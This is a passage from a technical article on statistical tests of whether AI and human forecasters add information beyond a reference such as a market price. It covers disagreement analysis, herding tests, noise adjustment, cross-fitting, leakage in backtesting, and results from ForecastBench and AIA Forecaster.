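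Checking the 100 disagreements by hand will find 40 of R's 100 errors, compared with about 10 from checking 100 random items. The other 60 errors are on items where M and R agree. R's accuracy on those items is 93.3%, only slightly above its overall 90%, so agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in practice. Its testbed runs several models on the same task, and the first wrong translation to be accepted was discovered because a second model, tried for cost reasons, disagreed about it. The paper argues that agreement is less reassuring because models share training data and so may share mistakes.

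There are therefore two questions to ask about M's departures:

- Does disagreement flag R's errors? To find out, compare R's accuracy where M departs with R's accuracy where M agrees.
- Is M's answer the better one? To find out, compare M's accuracy with R's on the disagreement set, using McNemar's test.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions on which two models are unlikely to differ, because they cost money to run and add nothing to McNemar's test. But a test of whether disagreements flag R's errors needs the questions on which the models agree, because it compares R's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the disagreements. Both tests also need correct labels, or a justified departure may count as an error.

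The two questions can have very different answers. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares a Mistral model with a Llama 3 model on Winogrande, a benchmark with two options per question. Exactly one of the models was right on 241 questions, split 121 to 120, so McNemar's test can't show that either model is more accurate. But because each model was right on only about half of these questions, a disagreement did indicate that neither answer was more reliable than a coin toss.

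### More than two options

With several options, M and R can disagree and both be wrong. The identity still holds, but M now only needs to be right on more of the disagreements than R, which can be fewer than half. Suppose M is again right on 40 of its 100 departures, R is right on 30, and neither is right on the other 30. If R still gets 900 items right in total, M gets 910, whereas the same 40% made M worse than R when there were two options. McNemar's test compares the 40 with the 30 and leaves out the items that both get wrong. Its exact p-value is about 0.28, so this gain could easily be luck.

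Knowing that R is wrong gives the right answer when there are two options, but with four options it leaves three, and a random choice among them is right a third of the time. In this example, R is wrong on 70 of the departures and M is right on 40 of those (57%), so M also helps identify the correct answer. A different system might depart mostly where R is wrong but choose its answers at random, in which case its departures would only help identify R's errors.

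M's departures can improve on R's answers even if R is no more likely to be wrong where M departs. Suppose that on a set of very hard questions, R is right 30% of the time, whether or not M agrees, and M is right on 40% of its departures. R is then just as reliable when M departs as when it agrees, but M's answer is still the better choice when they differ.

### Do numerical forecasts depart too far, or not far enough?

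*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) tests whether financial analysts herd, meaning that they move their predictions of a company's earnings towards the average of other analysts' predictions. Numerical forecasts are almost never exactly right, so the paper counts how often they turn out too high or too low instead of counting right answers. Here R is the average of the other analysts' predictions, or consensus, M is one analyst's forecast, and Y is the earnings that the company reports.

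The test has three steps:

1. Take the forecasts above the consensus and find the share that were higher than actual earnings.
2. Take the forecasts below the consensus and find the share that were lower than actual earnings.
3. Average the two shares. The result is the statistic S.

An analyst who reports her best estimate should be too high about as often as she is too low, whatever the consensus was when she made the forecast, so S should be 0.5. Suppose the consensus is 10 and her best estimate is 14. If she herds and reports 12, earnings will usually be higher than her forecast, and S will be below 0.5. If she exaggerates and reports 16, earnings will usually be lower, and S will be above 0.5.

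Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect every company. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) applied the test to 77,279 earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2005. In 1998, 83% of all forecasts were too high. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 86% were too high, which on its own would suggest extreme exaggeration. But of those below the consensus, only 18.5% were too low, which would suggest extreme herding. The average was 0.523, because the bad year raised one share and lowered the other. Widespread optimism among analysts largely cancels out in the same way.

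If analysts report their best estimates, the standard error of S is ¼·√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of forecasts above and below the consensus. With 100 of each, the standard error is 0.035, so a value above about 0.57 or below about 0.43 would be significant at the 5% level.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts do the opposite of herding, issuing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Naujoks and colleagues found the same in Germany, where S was 0.583 overall and above 0.5 in every year. Chen and Jiang used both a linear regression and a probability-based method in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, and also concluded that analysts give their private information too much weight.

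S measures whether departures are too large or too small. A regression version of the test in *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) shows most clearly how S relates to λ. This version regresses M's error, Y − M, on the departure, D. Because Y − M = (Y − R) − D, the slope is λ − 1. Exaggerated departures make the slope negative, so an S above 0.5 usually goes with a λ below 1.

But λ could be 0.7, making the departures valuable, or 0, making them worthless. Clements shows that forecasters who ignore one another and differ only because of random noise will appear to exaggerate. As the noise grows, the slope approaches −1.

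The German figure of 0.583 is compatible with either explanation. If errors and departures are normally distributed, it could come from pure-noise departures whose typical size is about 27% of the consensus's typical error, or from departures about twice that size with a λ of 0.5. In the second case, averaging each analyst's forecast with the consensus would give a mean squared error about 7% lower than the consensus's.

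Other evidence suggests that stock analysts' departures are informative as well as exaggerated. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, call a forecast bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. They found that bold forecasts were more accurate than others, and that analysts with better records were more likely to make them. The evidence that departures are informative is weaker for currencies. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine exchange rates and found more signs of exaggeration than of herding, but attribute the differences between forecasters mainly to differing views, noise and individual error.

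Informative departures of exactly the right size would produce an S of 0.5, but so would tiny random ones, so an S of 0.5 doesn't show that departures are uninformative. If M is the consensus plus noise with a typical size of 1% of the consensus's error, S is about 0.503, and it would take a huge number of forecasts to distinguish this from 0.5. The test is therefore of little use for a system that stays very close to its reference.

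### Splitting the results

A single figure for all disagreements can hide opposite results among subsets of them. Suppose that in the 1,000-item example R also outputs a confidence level, low or high, for each answer, and that the results divide as follows.

| R's confidence | R right where M agrees | R right where M departs | M right where M departs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (200 items) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
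| High (800 items) | 720 of 750 (96%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Using M's answer everywhere gives 880 right answers. Using it only where R's confidence is low gives 900 − 20 + 30 = 910, 10 more than R alone.

Splitting by confidence also shows whether M's departures add information beyond R's reported confidence. In this table they do, because R is less accurate where M departs at both confidence levels. Suppose instead that M had departed at random on 100 of the 200 low-confidence items and nowhere else. R would have been right on about 70% of the disagreements and 92% of the agreements, so M's departures would have looked like a good warning of R's errors, but they would have added nothing for anyone who could see R's confidence. The comparison therefore has to hold R's confidence fixed. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does this by comparing agreements with disagreements within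 each confidence level and combining the results into a single test.

Khan and T tested this with their two versions of Qwen3-0.6B. R was the 8-bit version, and the warning was a low probability from the 6-bit version for R's answer. They scored the warning by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a stronger warning than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The warning scored 0.684, but R's own uncertainty scored 0.682 with no extra computation. Combining the 6-bit version's output with measures of R's confidence raised the score only to 0.691. The warning did slightly worse than R's own uncertainty where R was most confident (0.658 against 0.673) and slightly better in the middle third of questions (0.580 against 0.551). The small gain from combining them was real, because it disappeared when Khan and T shuffled the 6-bit version's results among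 questions from the same benchmark with similar uncertainty.

When M is very poor, disagreement can even be a sign that R is right. A 3-bit version of the model answered almost at random and differed most from R where R was confident. One measure of their disagreement had an AUROC of 0.410 for predicting R's errors, so R was more often right where the disagreement was greater.

A model from another family can be much more useful. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, took answers from one small model and measured how improbable they were under another. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, this measure predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. For one pair of models the scores were 0.90 and 0.50, where 0.50 is no better than chance, so the second model helped detect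 errors that the first model's uncertainty did not. On a set of trivia questions, however, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes predicted errors better.

The size of the departure matters too. If a tester rounds two systems' probabilities to "yes" or "no", 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement, while 0.51 and 0.99 count as an agreement. Small departures may be little more than rounding error. When Khan and T stored the model's weights with 8 bits instead of 16, 5% of its answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. A forecaster might likewise make many small, meaningless changes to a market price and a few large ones in response to news. Averaging over all the changes could hide the value of the large ones.

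The tester should choose these splits before seeing the results. If M adds no information and someone tries ten independent splits, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. If a split was chosen because its result looked good, its p-value overstates the evidence, and the finding needs to be tested again on new data. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests whether language models adopt false answers, names one McNemar comparison as its main test and labels all the others exploratory. Khan and T chose their disagreement measure on half of the questions and reported its performance on the other half. Each part of a split also contains fewer disagreements than the whole, so accuracy on it varies more by chance.

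Their results also show how easily a pattern found afterwards can mislead. For the 0.6B model, disagreement added information on two science benchmarks but not clearly on MMLU or HellaSwag. The model was most accurate on the science questions, which could suggest that disagreement helps only when a model is doing more than guessing. But when Khan and T repeated the analysis with a larger model, the science benchmarks showed no gain, and the only clear gain was on HellaSwag.

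## What can make these tests give the wrong answer?

A test of departures can miss information that M adds, or appear to find information in M that actually came from R, luck or future data. Most of the causes are well understood and have a remedy, though it tends to need more data.

### Noise

Pure-noise departures raise M's mean squared error by E[D²]. A noisy M can therefore have a higher error than R even when its departures contain real information, because the noise can add more error than the information removes.

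Economists know this problem from comparing a small model with a larger one that contains it as a special case. If the larger model's extra variables are useless, their true coefficients are zero. The estimated coefficients almost never are, so the larger model's forecasts are noisier. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed removing the cost of the noise before comparing the errors:

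adjusted difference = MSE(R) − [MSE(M) − mean of D²].

Setting w to 1 in the earlier formula for MSE(R + wD) reduces the adjusted difference to

2 × mean of (Y − R)D.

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the average product that Harvey and colleagues used to test for encompassing, so adjusting the comparison of errors turns it into an encompassing test.

Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations in which the extra variables were useless, so a test at the 10% level should have rejected about 10% of the time. The median rejection rate was 0.8% for the unadjusted test and 8.0% for the adjusted one. A test that almost never rejects will also miss real information. In one simulated case where the extra variable lowered the error by about 5%, the unadjusted test detected the improvement in 3% of samples and the adjusted test in 19%.

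The adjustment can reverse a test's conclusion on real data. Clark and West forecast US economic growth for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004, with models fitted to the previous 67 quarters. R used only the last quarter's growth, and M added an index of economic activity. M's mean squared error was 3.93 against R's 3.89, so the index seemed useless. But the average squared departure was about 1, and after the adjustment M's advantage was significant (t = 2.07). These figures imply a λ of about 0.48, just below the 0.5 M needs to beat R. An average of the two forecasts would have beaten both.

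The simulations use nested models with estimated coefficients. A language model that can see the market price could copy it, but it is not a regression with a few extra coefficients, and its noise comes from sources such as random sampling and the wording of the prompt. The algebra still holds, because it applies to any two forecasts. If the language model is fixed and the questions are independent, an ordinary t-test on the products (Y − R)D is enough. But the reason for focusing on the adjusted error does not carry over, because a regression's estimation noise shrinks as data accumulate, whereas a language model's noise remains in every forecast. The unadjusted errors are therefore the relevant ones for deciding whether to replace R with M, perhaps after averaging several of M's runs on each question.

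### Near-copying

When M nearly copies R, the estimated regression weights become very imprecise. As *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) explains, the variance of the estimated weight grows as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the forecasts. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by about 5. For a model that copies as closely as GPT-4.5, an estimate from 122 market questions is about as precise as one from one or two questions would be if the forecasts were uncorrelated.

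Estimating λ from the departures does not solve the problem, because a near-copier's departures are tiny. The standard error of λ is roughly the typical size of R's error, divided by the typical size of a departure and by the square root of the number of questions. Suppose there are 122 questions and R has a Brier score of 0.16, so its typical error is 0.4. If M typically departs by 0.2, the standard error is 0.18. If M typically departs by 0.02, it is 1.8, and the 95% interval extends about 3.5 either side of the estimate. With an interval that wide, we can't tell whether the departures are useless, exactly right or in the wrong direction.

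The usual test statistic can break down when the two models are nearly identical. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (Pitarakis, 2023) describes how, as two nested models converge, the average product and its standard error can both shrink to zero, so the statistic approaches 0/0. Similarly, when a language model copies most prices exactly, nearly all the products are zero and the result depends on a handful of questions.

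One remedy is to force the weight to lie between 0 and 1, which adds a small bias but greatly reduces the variance. But this can't reveal a negative weight, and the interval may still be wide. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, restricted weights this way on one set of questions and gave the market price a weight of 0.14, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.58, so the price could have added nothing or deserved more than half the weight.

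It is better to obtain larger departures, for instance by asking M for a forecast before it sees R. If that isn't possible, the tester should report the interval as well as the p-value. It also helps to calculate how much the departures could improve the Brier score. If they are typically 0.02, E[D²] is 0.0004, so the improvement would be only 0.0004 even with a λ of 1.

### Small samples

When a regression is scored on the data it was fitted to, including M improves the fit by chance even if M adds no information. Twice the total gain in log-likelihood then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. With N items, the average gain per item is therefore about 1/(2N), or 0.01 nats for 50 items and 0.002 nats for 250. Each additional coefficient for M adds the same amount.

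Cross-fitting removes this bias by never scoring a regression on the items used to fit it:

1. Divide the items at random into, say, five parts.
2. Fit the regression with R alone, and the regression with R and M, on four of the parts.
3. Compare the log-likelihoods of the two regressions on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth, then average the gains.

The tester has to redo all the fitting on the four parts each time, including any correction to R and any choice of disagreement measure. Related items also have to stay in the same part. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), which examines prediction markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, used five parts and kept all the markets created by the same person in one part.

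With cross-fitting, a useless M will on average appear slightly harmful, because its estimated weight is noise. With 50 items in five parts, the expected gain is about −0.0125 nats. This loss can hide a small real contribution. The noise in the weight also adds variance to the combined forecast, equal to the variance of the weight times the variance of the departures. For this reason, *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, suggests a simple average, or weights that ignore the correlation between errors, when there is little past data. An average needs no fitting, so it can be scored on every item. It beats R whenever λ is above 1/4, but it will miss weaker information.

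### Faults in the reference

Allowing for R's bias is hard because market prices have complicated biases. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were too close to 50%. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolved corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Weather prices were too far from 50% in the last two days before resolution. On Kalshi, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather.

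A language model that made political forecasts bolder and weather forecasts more cautious would therefore improve on the price without knowing anything about a particular election or storm. No function of the price alone can do the same, because the two kinds of contract need different corrections at the same price. The model adds information by the strict definition, since its output helps to show what kind of question it is answering, but anyone who can read the question already knows that. So the baseline should include a flexible function of R for each subject and each length of time before the outcome.

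Such a baseline needs plenty of data. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) looked for bias in 178 resolved Polymarket contracts, sorted into ten price ranges. In the 20-to-30-cent range, 12% of 33 contracts paid out, against the 25% their prices implied. That gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and with ten ranges, chance alone would produce at least one gap that large about 60% of the time. Learning the correction from a large archive of older prices is safer than learning it from the questions used to test M.

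The correction matters even if it is small. In *Crowds Believe in You*, a correction based on the price and a few facts about each market lowered the Brier score only from 0.105 to 0.102. But a good forecaster's departures may not improve the score by more than that, so an uncorrected bias could account for the whole apparent improvement.

The alternative is to shuffle M's answers among items with the same R, recompute M's score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If M adds nothing, its real score should look like one of the shuffled scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is valid because, among items with the same R, an M that adds nothing is independent of the outcome, so every assignment of its answers is equally likely. The shuffle doesn't require a model of how R relates to Y.

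Alur and colleagues used this method in their study of emergency-room doctors. They formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the risk score, then swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors treated the two patients differently and the outcomes also differed, which was true of 44 pairs. The swap made the decisions worse in 42 of them and better in 2, so the doctors could distinguish between patients whose inputs to the score were the same. Yet their decisions were right only 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted patients with scores above 7 was right 79% of the time.

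Exact matches are rare when R is a probability. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* describes the usual compromise, which is to shuffle within narrow ranges of R. This can give the wrong answer when a model nearly copies R. Among items where R is between 0.60 and 0.70, such a model will still give higher answers to the likelier events. Shuffling destroys this pattern, which makes the model wrongly appear to add information. The tester can avoid this by shuffling the departures instead and adding them back to each item's own R. This works if departures of a given size are about equally common throughout the range. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general solution, which makes some shuffles more likely than others to preserve the relation between M and R. It requires a good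 estimate of that relation.

### Hard items

People and models disagree more about hard questions. Disagreement can therefore predict errors without revealing anything about whose judgement to trust.

Agreement between models can look like a sign of reliability when it only reflects which cases are easy to predict. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) studied seven AI investment advisers, all built on Google's Gemini models, that predicted three-month returns for 232 assets in four batches. Ramdowar sorted the 928 forecasts into quarters by how much the advisers disagreed. From the quarter with the least disagreement to the quarter with the most, the error of the advisers' average forecast rose from 10.3 to 21.1 percentage points, while the error of a forecast of no change rose from 9.9 to 21.2. The advisers disagreed more about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to predict.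 Relative to the no-change forecast, they did no better when they agreed.

Item difficulty can also distort a test that compares M's accuracy where it departs from R with M's accuracy elsewhere, instead of with R's accuracy on the same items. A test of whether departures flag R's errors needs a control for difficulty, such as R's confidence. If R is a market price, the price can serve as this control, because prices near 0.5 mark the hardest questions. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) controls for the entropy of the price, which is highest at 0.5, and reports that this entropy was strongly related to its measure of forecasting error. If R gives only a label, with no confidence, the tester needs another measure of difficulty, such as how often people disagree about the item.

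### Related items and many systems

Ten questions about one election are not ten independent tests. If each event has m questions, and the products (Y − R)D for any two questions about the same event have a correlation of r, the variance of the average product is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent questions. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so 500 questions give about the same precision as 91 independent ones.

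One can avoid this by including at most one question per real-world event, as Tao, Li and Fan (2026) did in *ForecastGym*. They also collected several forecasts for each question as the event approached, and averaged these before computing the uncertainty. When several questions share an event, the standard approach is to resample whole events instead of single questions. When Le allowed for contracts that shared an event, about half of the apparent variation in market bias across subjects and time horizons turned out to be estimation noise.

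Items can also be related through time. Ramdowar found that choosing the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility gave an error 2.3 points lower than choosing the quarter with the least disagreement. The 95% interval, computed by resampling assets, excluded zero. But without the first of the four batches, the difference fell to 0.02 points. Resampling assets can't show how much a result depends on one unusual period, so the tester should repeat the analysis with each period left out in turn.

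Testing many systems carries the same risk as trying many splits of the data. If 20 systems add no real information and their results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%, so the best-scoring system needs a second test on new questions. Dividing the threshold by the number of systems, which lowers it to 0.25% here, brings that chance back to about 5% but makes real information harder to detect. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, instead test all the methods jointly and then sort them into groups with no detectable difference in performance.

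### Leaked answers and chosen questions

Researchers often test forecasters on past events, because waiting for new ones takes months. If M finds the answer in its training data or search results, a test will correctly show that M adds information to the old price, but that information wasn't available when the price was set.

Date filters on web searches do not prevent this. After 60 questions had been settled, Tao and colleagues repeated the original searches for them, limiting each search engine to pages from before the forecast date. With one engine, Exa, the results virtually revealed the outcome on 92% of the questions. Some pages have no date, and others keep their original date after someone rewrites them, as when a preview of a game becomes a report of the score. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with Exa's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with results that another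 engine, Tavily, had returned before the events. Tavily's filtered results also leaked information about the outcomes, which lowered the score to 0.137.

Even a faint leak can distort a test. Suppose M starts from R and a leak moves it a fraction w of the way to the outcome, so that D = w(Y − R) and λ = 1/w. M's squared error is then (1 − w)² times R's, so the leak removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error. Half the leaked signal produces three-quarters of the full improvement, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. A leak that moves M only a tenth of the way lowers the squared error by 19% and gives a λ of 10. A λ far above 1 is therefore a reason to look for a leak, although excessive caution in M can also produce a high λ.

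The usual check for leaks compares a model's performance before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie ran a check like this on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after their training data ended. Four of the models appeared to have leaks, though the answers could not have been in that data. They did better on the older questions because their training data was less out of date for those. Collecting M's forecasts before the outcomes exist is safest. As a reusable alternative, Tao and colleagues save search results every two days while questions are open, so researchers can give the same results to other models later. R has to come from the same moment as M's forecast, since even a mediocre forecaster can add information to a week-old price.

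The choice of questions can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues note that researchers often use later news reports to write questions about the past, so the fact that a question was asked can hint at what happened.

Letting a system choose its questions can distort its score even without a leak, because it can choose easy ones. On the quarter of assets with the lowest past volatility, Ramdowar's advisers had an average error of 7.97 points, about half their overall 15.15, but the no-change forecast had an error of 8.00 on the same assets. If a system may skip questions, a simple remedy is to fill in R's answer for each one it skips. Those questions then score the same as submitting R unchanged (the copy line), so only the system's departures from R can move its score above or below that line.

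### How many items are enough?

A test may miss a real difference between M and R because it had too few disagreements. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting that M is right more often than R, in a two-sided test at the 5% level with two possible answers per item.

| M's true accuracy on disagreements | Disagreements needed | Items needed if M departs on 20% | Items needed if M departs on 5% |
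|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | about 3,900 | about 15,700 |
| 60% | 194 | about 970 | about 3,900 |
| 70% | 47 | about 240 | about 940 |

It takes far fewer disagreements to show that M's departures flag R's errors. If R is right 90% of the time overall and M is right on 40% of its departures, as in the previous section's example, about 15 disagreements will usually be enough to distinguish that 40% from R's overall error rate of 10%.

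For numerical forecasts, the number of items needed is about 7.85 times R's mean squared error, divided by λ²·E[D²], the improvement from the best use of the departures. If R's Brier score is 0.16 and λ is 0.3, the test needs about 350 items when typical departures are 0.2 and about 35,000 when they are 0.02.

The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, which is about how many standard errors from zero an effect must be to have an 80% chance of detection. Zhang and Stadie report this minimum detectable effect beside every result that found no leak. In their main comparison of leading models it ranged from 0.05 to 0.11 on a Brier scale, so smaller leaks could easily have gone unnoticed. Any claim that a system adds nothing should also include the minimum detectable effect.

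### Two checks on the design

The first check is to run M with and without R in its input, and test both sets of forecasts against R. If only the forecasts made without R add information, M is discarding useful information when it is given R. If only the forecasts made with R add information, M may be using R as a starting point for real analysis, or may just be correcting R's bias, which a better baseline would reveal. In the runs without R, M's search results must not contain R either, so Tao and colleagues removed any that showed the question's market price.

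The comparison should use the incremental log-likelihood, not the error or λ. If M keeps a fraction k of each departure when it is given R, its λ is divided by k and its error changes, but its information about the outcome stays the same. Tao and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash kept about half of its departure from the market price when it was given that price. Its Brier score improved by 0.018, leaving it 0.010 behind the market instead of 0.028. This improvement doesn't show that it kept the right departures, because halving departures that contained no information would have cut the gap by three-quarters, to 0.007.

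Prompt wording can matter too. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a study of markets about which words companies will use in earnings calls, obtained better-calibrated forecasts by presenting the price as a baseline for the model to evaluate.

The second check is a positive control, in which the tester plants a known amount of information and sees whether the test finds it. For example, one can copy R, move the copy slightly towards the truth on a random tenth of the items, and run the whole analysis. Repeating this with smaller changes shows the smallest amount of information the test can detect. When no information is planted, the test should report finding some only about as often as its significance level allows.

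Zhang and Stadie compared two copies of a language model. Both read the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's documents included the outcomes. Each question had a random number of documents, from 0 to 64. The difference in Brier score between the copies was −0.003 for questions with no documents, which is indistinguishable from zero, and rose steadily to 0.063 for questions with 64.

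In the same control, a test for a jump in performance at the date when the planted answers stopped also overstated the effect. It gave an estimate of 0.052, roughly twice the true average effect of 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had also learned to favour "no" on later questions, which made its later forecasts worse and widened the gap.

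## Do AI forecasters know anything the market price does not?

Researchers have compared hundreds of AI forecasters with market prices, and nearly all were less accurate than the price. A few still seem to have added information to it, and all of these could use recent news or documents.

### The price as an answer to copy

Each round of ForecastBench has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and a program generates the dataset questions from sources such as stock prices and Wikipedia. The research group Epoch AI points out that models can't have learned the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them when the forecasts are due.

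Each market question comes with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Forecasters on the main leaderboard may use it, so these questions show what a model does when it could copy a good answer. Dataset questions have no price, so they can't test this.

ForecastBench reports scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. For market questions, the scoring program first adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error on each question, then adding back the market's average error over all questions. Dominus used this rule to calculate the copy line for August 2026, which is the score a forecaster would have received by submitting the price from the prompt. The adjusted Brier score would have been about 0.0845, for an index of 70.93.

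ForecastBench also runs a selection of models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus compared 30 such runs. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. In Brier scores, that is an improvement from about 0.235 to 0.102. The price therefore accounts for most of these models' accuracy on market questions, and they would have scored even better by submitting it unchanged.

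Their departures from the price could still add information, because λ could be between 0 and 1/2. Testing this requires combining the forecasts with the price.

### A system that lost to the price but improved on it

Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater ran this test in *AIA Forecaster*, published in November 2025. In their system, ten agents search the news separately and each makes a forecast. A supervisor agent runs further searches to settle their disagreements. A final step moves the combined probability away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

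The researchers tested the system on 322 liquid markets in politics, economics and technology. It made forecasts at five dates for each market, or 1,610 in all, and had a Brier score of 0.126, against 0.111 for the market price. They then fitted the best mixture of the system's forecasts and the market prices, with weights that summed to one. The system got a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47, and the mixture scored 0.106, better than either alone.

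These figures fit the one-half rule. The system's error was 0.0152 higher than the price's, a difference that should equal E[D²](1 − 2λ). With λ at 0.33, E[D²] is 0.0152/0.34, or about 0.045, so a typical departure was about 0.21. The best mixture should lower the price's error by λ²·E[D²], or 0.0049, to the published 0.106.

The interval around 0.33 doesn't seem too narrow, even though five forecasts of the same market are not independent. It is about as wide as the previous section's formula gives for 322 independent questions.

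*Forecasting Future Language* reports a similar result for GPT-5.1 on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. A week before each call, the model was given the price, recent news and the transcript of the previous call. A mixture with 30% of the weight on the model scored slightly better than the price alone. The table compares the two studies and a smaller test of AIA Forecaster. The typical departures, and the λ for GPT-5.1, were calculated from the published scores.

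| Questions | Price's Brier score | System's Brier score | λ | Typical departure | Mixture's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster, 1,610 liquid-market forecasts | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.106 |
| GPT-5.1, 856 earnings-call markets | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.139 |
| AIA Forecaster, 76 ForecastBench questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.079 |

The evidence for GPT-5.1 is weaker. The mixture improved on the price by only 0.001, and many of the outcomes were related because the 856 markets came from 70 earnings calls.

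On the 76 ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster beat the price and got nearly all the weight in the mixture of the two. But it had seen the price, and when the researchers withheld it, the system's score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085. The price could therefore be useful and still get little weight, because the system's forecast already reflected it. The weight is also very uncertain, as the previous section noted. By the one-half rule, the best mixture should have scored 0.075, about the same as the system alone. The published mixture scored 0.079 because the researchers estimated the weight separately for each question from the other 75, which are too few for a precise estimate.

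On the liquid markets, some of the gain may have come from correcting a bias in the price. Le found that political prices tend to be too close to 50%, and AIA Forecaster is designed to move its forecasts away from 50%, so mixing them in could move the price further from 50%. A regression with free weights would have allowed for this.

Leaked outcomes could also have improved the system's score. The researchers estimate that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. When they assumed the worst about every question with several suspicious results, the system's ForecastBench score changed by less than 1%. But leaks can matter a lot. With OpenAI's OSS-120b, one of the models they tried, 17% of the news searches leaked. The score on the liquid markets was 0.108, better than the market's, but the researchers dismissed that result as illusory.

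To rule out leaked outcomes, the researchers ran the system nightly in August 2025 on markets that were still open, without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, against 0.111 for the market (lower is better). Search greatly improved the score, but the sample was too small to show that the system was better than the market.

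### Why subtracting the market's score doesn't change a ranking

To rank forecasters by what they add to the price, one might subtract each forecaster's Brier score from the market's. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, shows that this produces the same ranking as the Brier score alone. (Vaticinus Research also builds forecasting systems.)

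Suppose that every forecaster answers the same n questions. Write Rᵢ for the price on question i, Mᵢ for one forecaster's answer and Yᵢ for the outcome. That forecaster's average advantage over the price is

(1/n) Σ [(Rᵢ − Yᵢ)² − (Mᵢ − Yᵢ)²] = Brier score of R − Brier score of M.

A forecaster's advantage is R's Brier score minus its own. R's score is the same for everyone, so ranking forecasters by advantage gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. If the market scores 0.10 and three forecasters score 0.09, 0.12 and 0.15, their advantages are 0.01, −0.02 and −0.05. A positive advantage means the forecaster beat the market price, which its Brier score alone doesn't show.

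When forecasters answer different questions, ranking them by advantage can give a different order from ranking them by Brier score, but only because some chose questions on which the market did badly. The usual remedy is to model each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. The market's error depends only on the question, so subtracting it changes the estimated difficulties but not the estimated skills.

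In the July 2024 round of ForecastBench, a ranking by advantage over the market would have put first a model that added no information to the market price. That model, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, had a Brier score of 0.100, which was the best of the 130 combinations of model and prompt but worse than the market's 0.069. Of the top 15 combinations, 14 had seen the price. GPT-4o's incremental log-likelihood, after a correction for chance, was −0.0005 nats.

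One could instead rank forecasters by their weight in an encompassing regression. To test how reliable this is, Vaticinus Research repeatedly split each round's questions into random halves, ranked the models on each half and correlated the two rankings. Over 25 rounds, the average correlation was 0.87 for the Brier score, 0.22 for the weight and 0.09 for the incremental log-likelihood. A single round therefore has too few questions to show which model adds the most, though averages over many models can still be informative.

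### Standard models over two years

Vaticinus Research calculated those averages for 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, using 370,972 forecasts from models ranging from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series. The average model added 0.0046 nats of information per forecast to the market price. About three-quarters of this was the gain that chance produces when a regression is scored on the data it was fitted to. Correcting for that gain left 0.0012 nats. With cross-fitting, the July 2024 round gave −0.001 nats.

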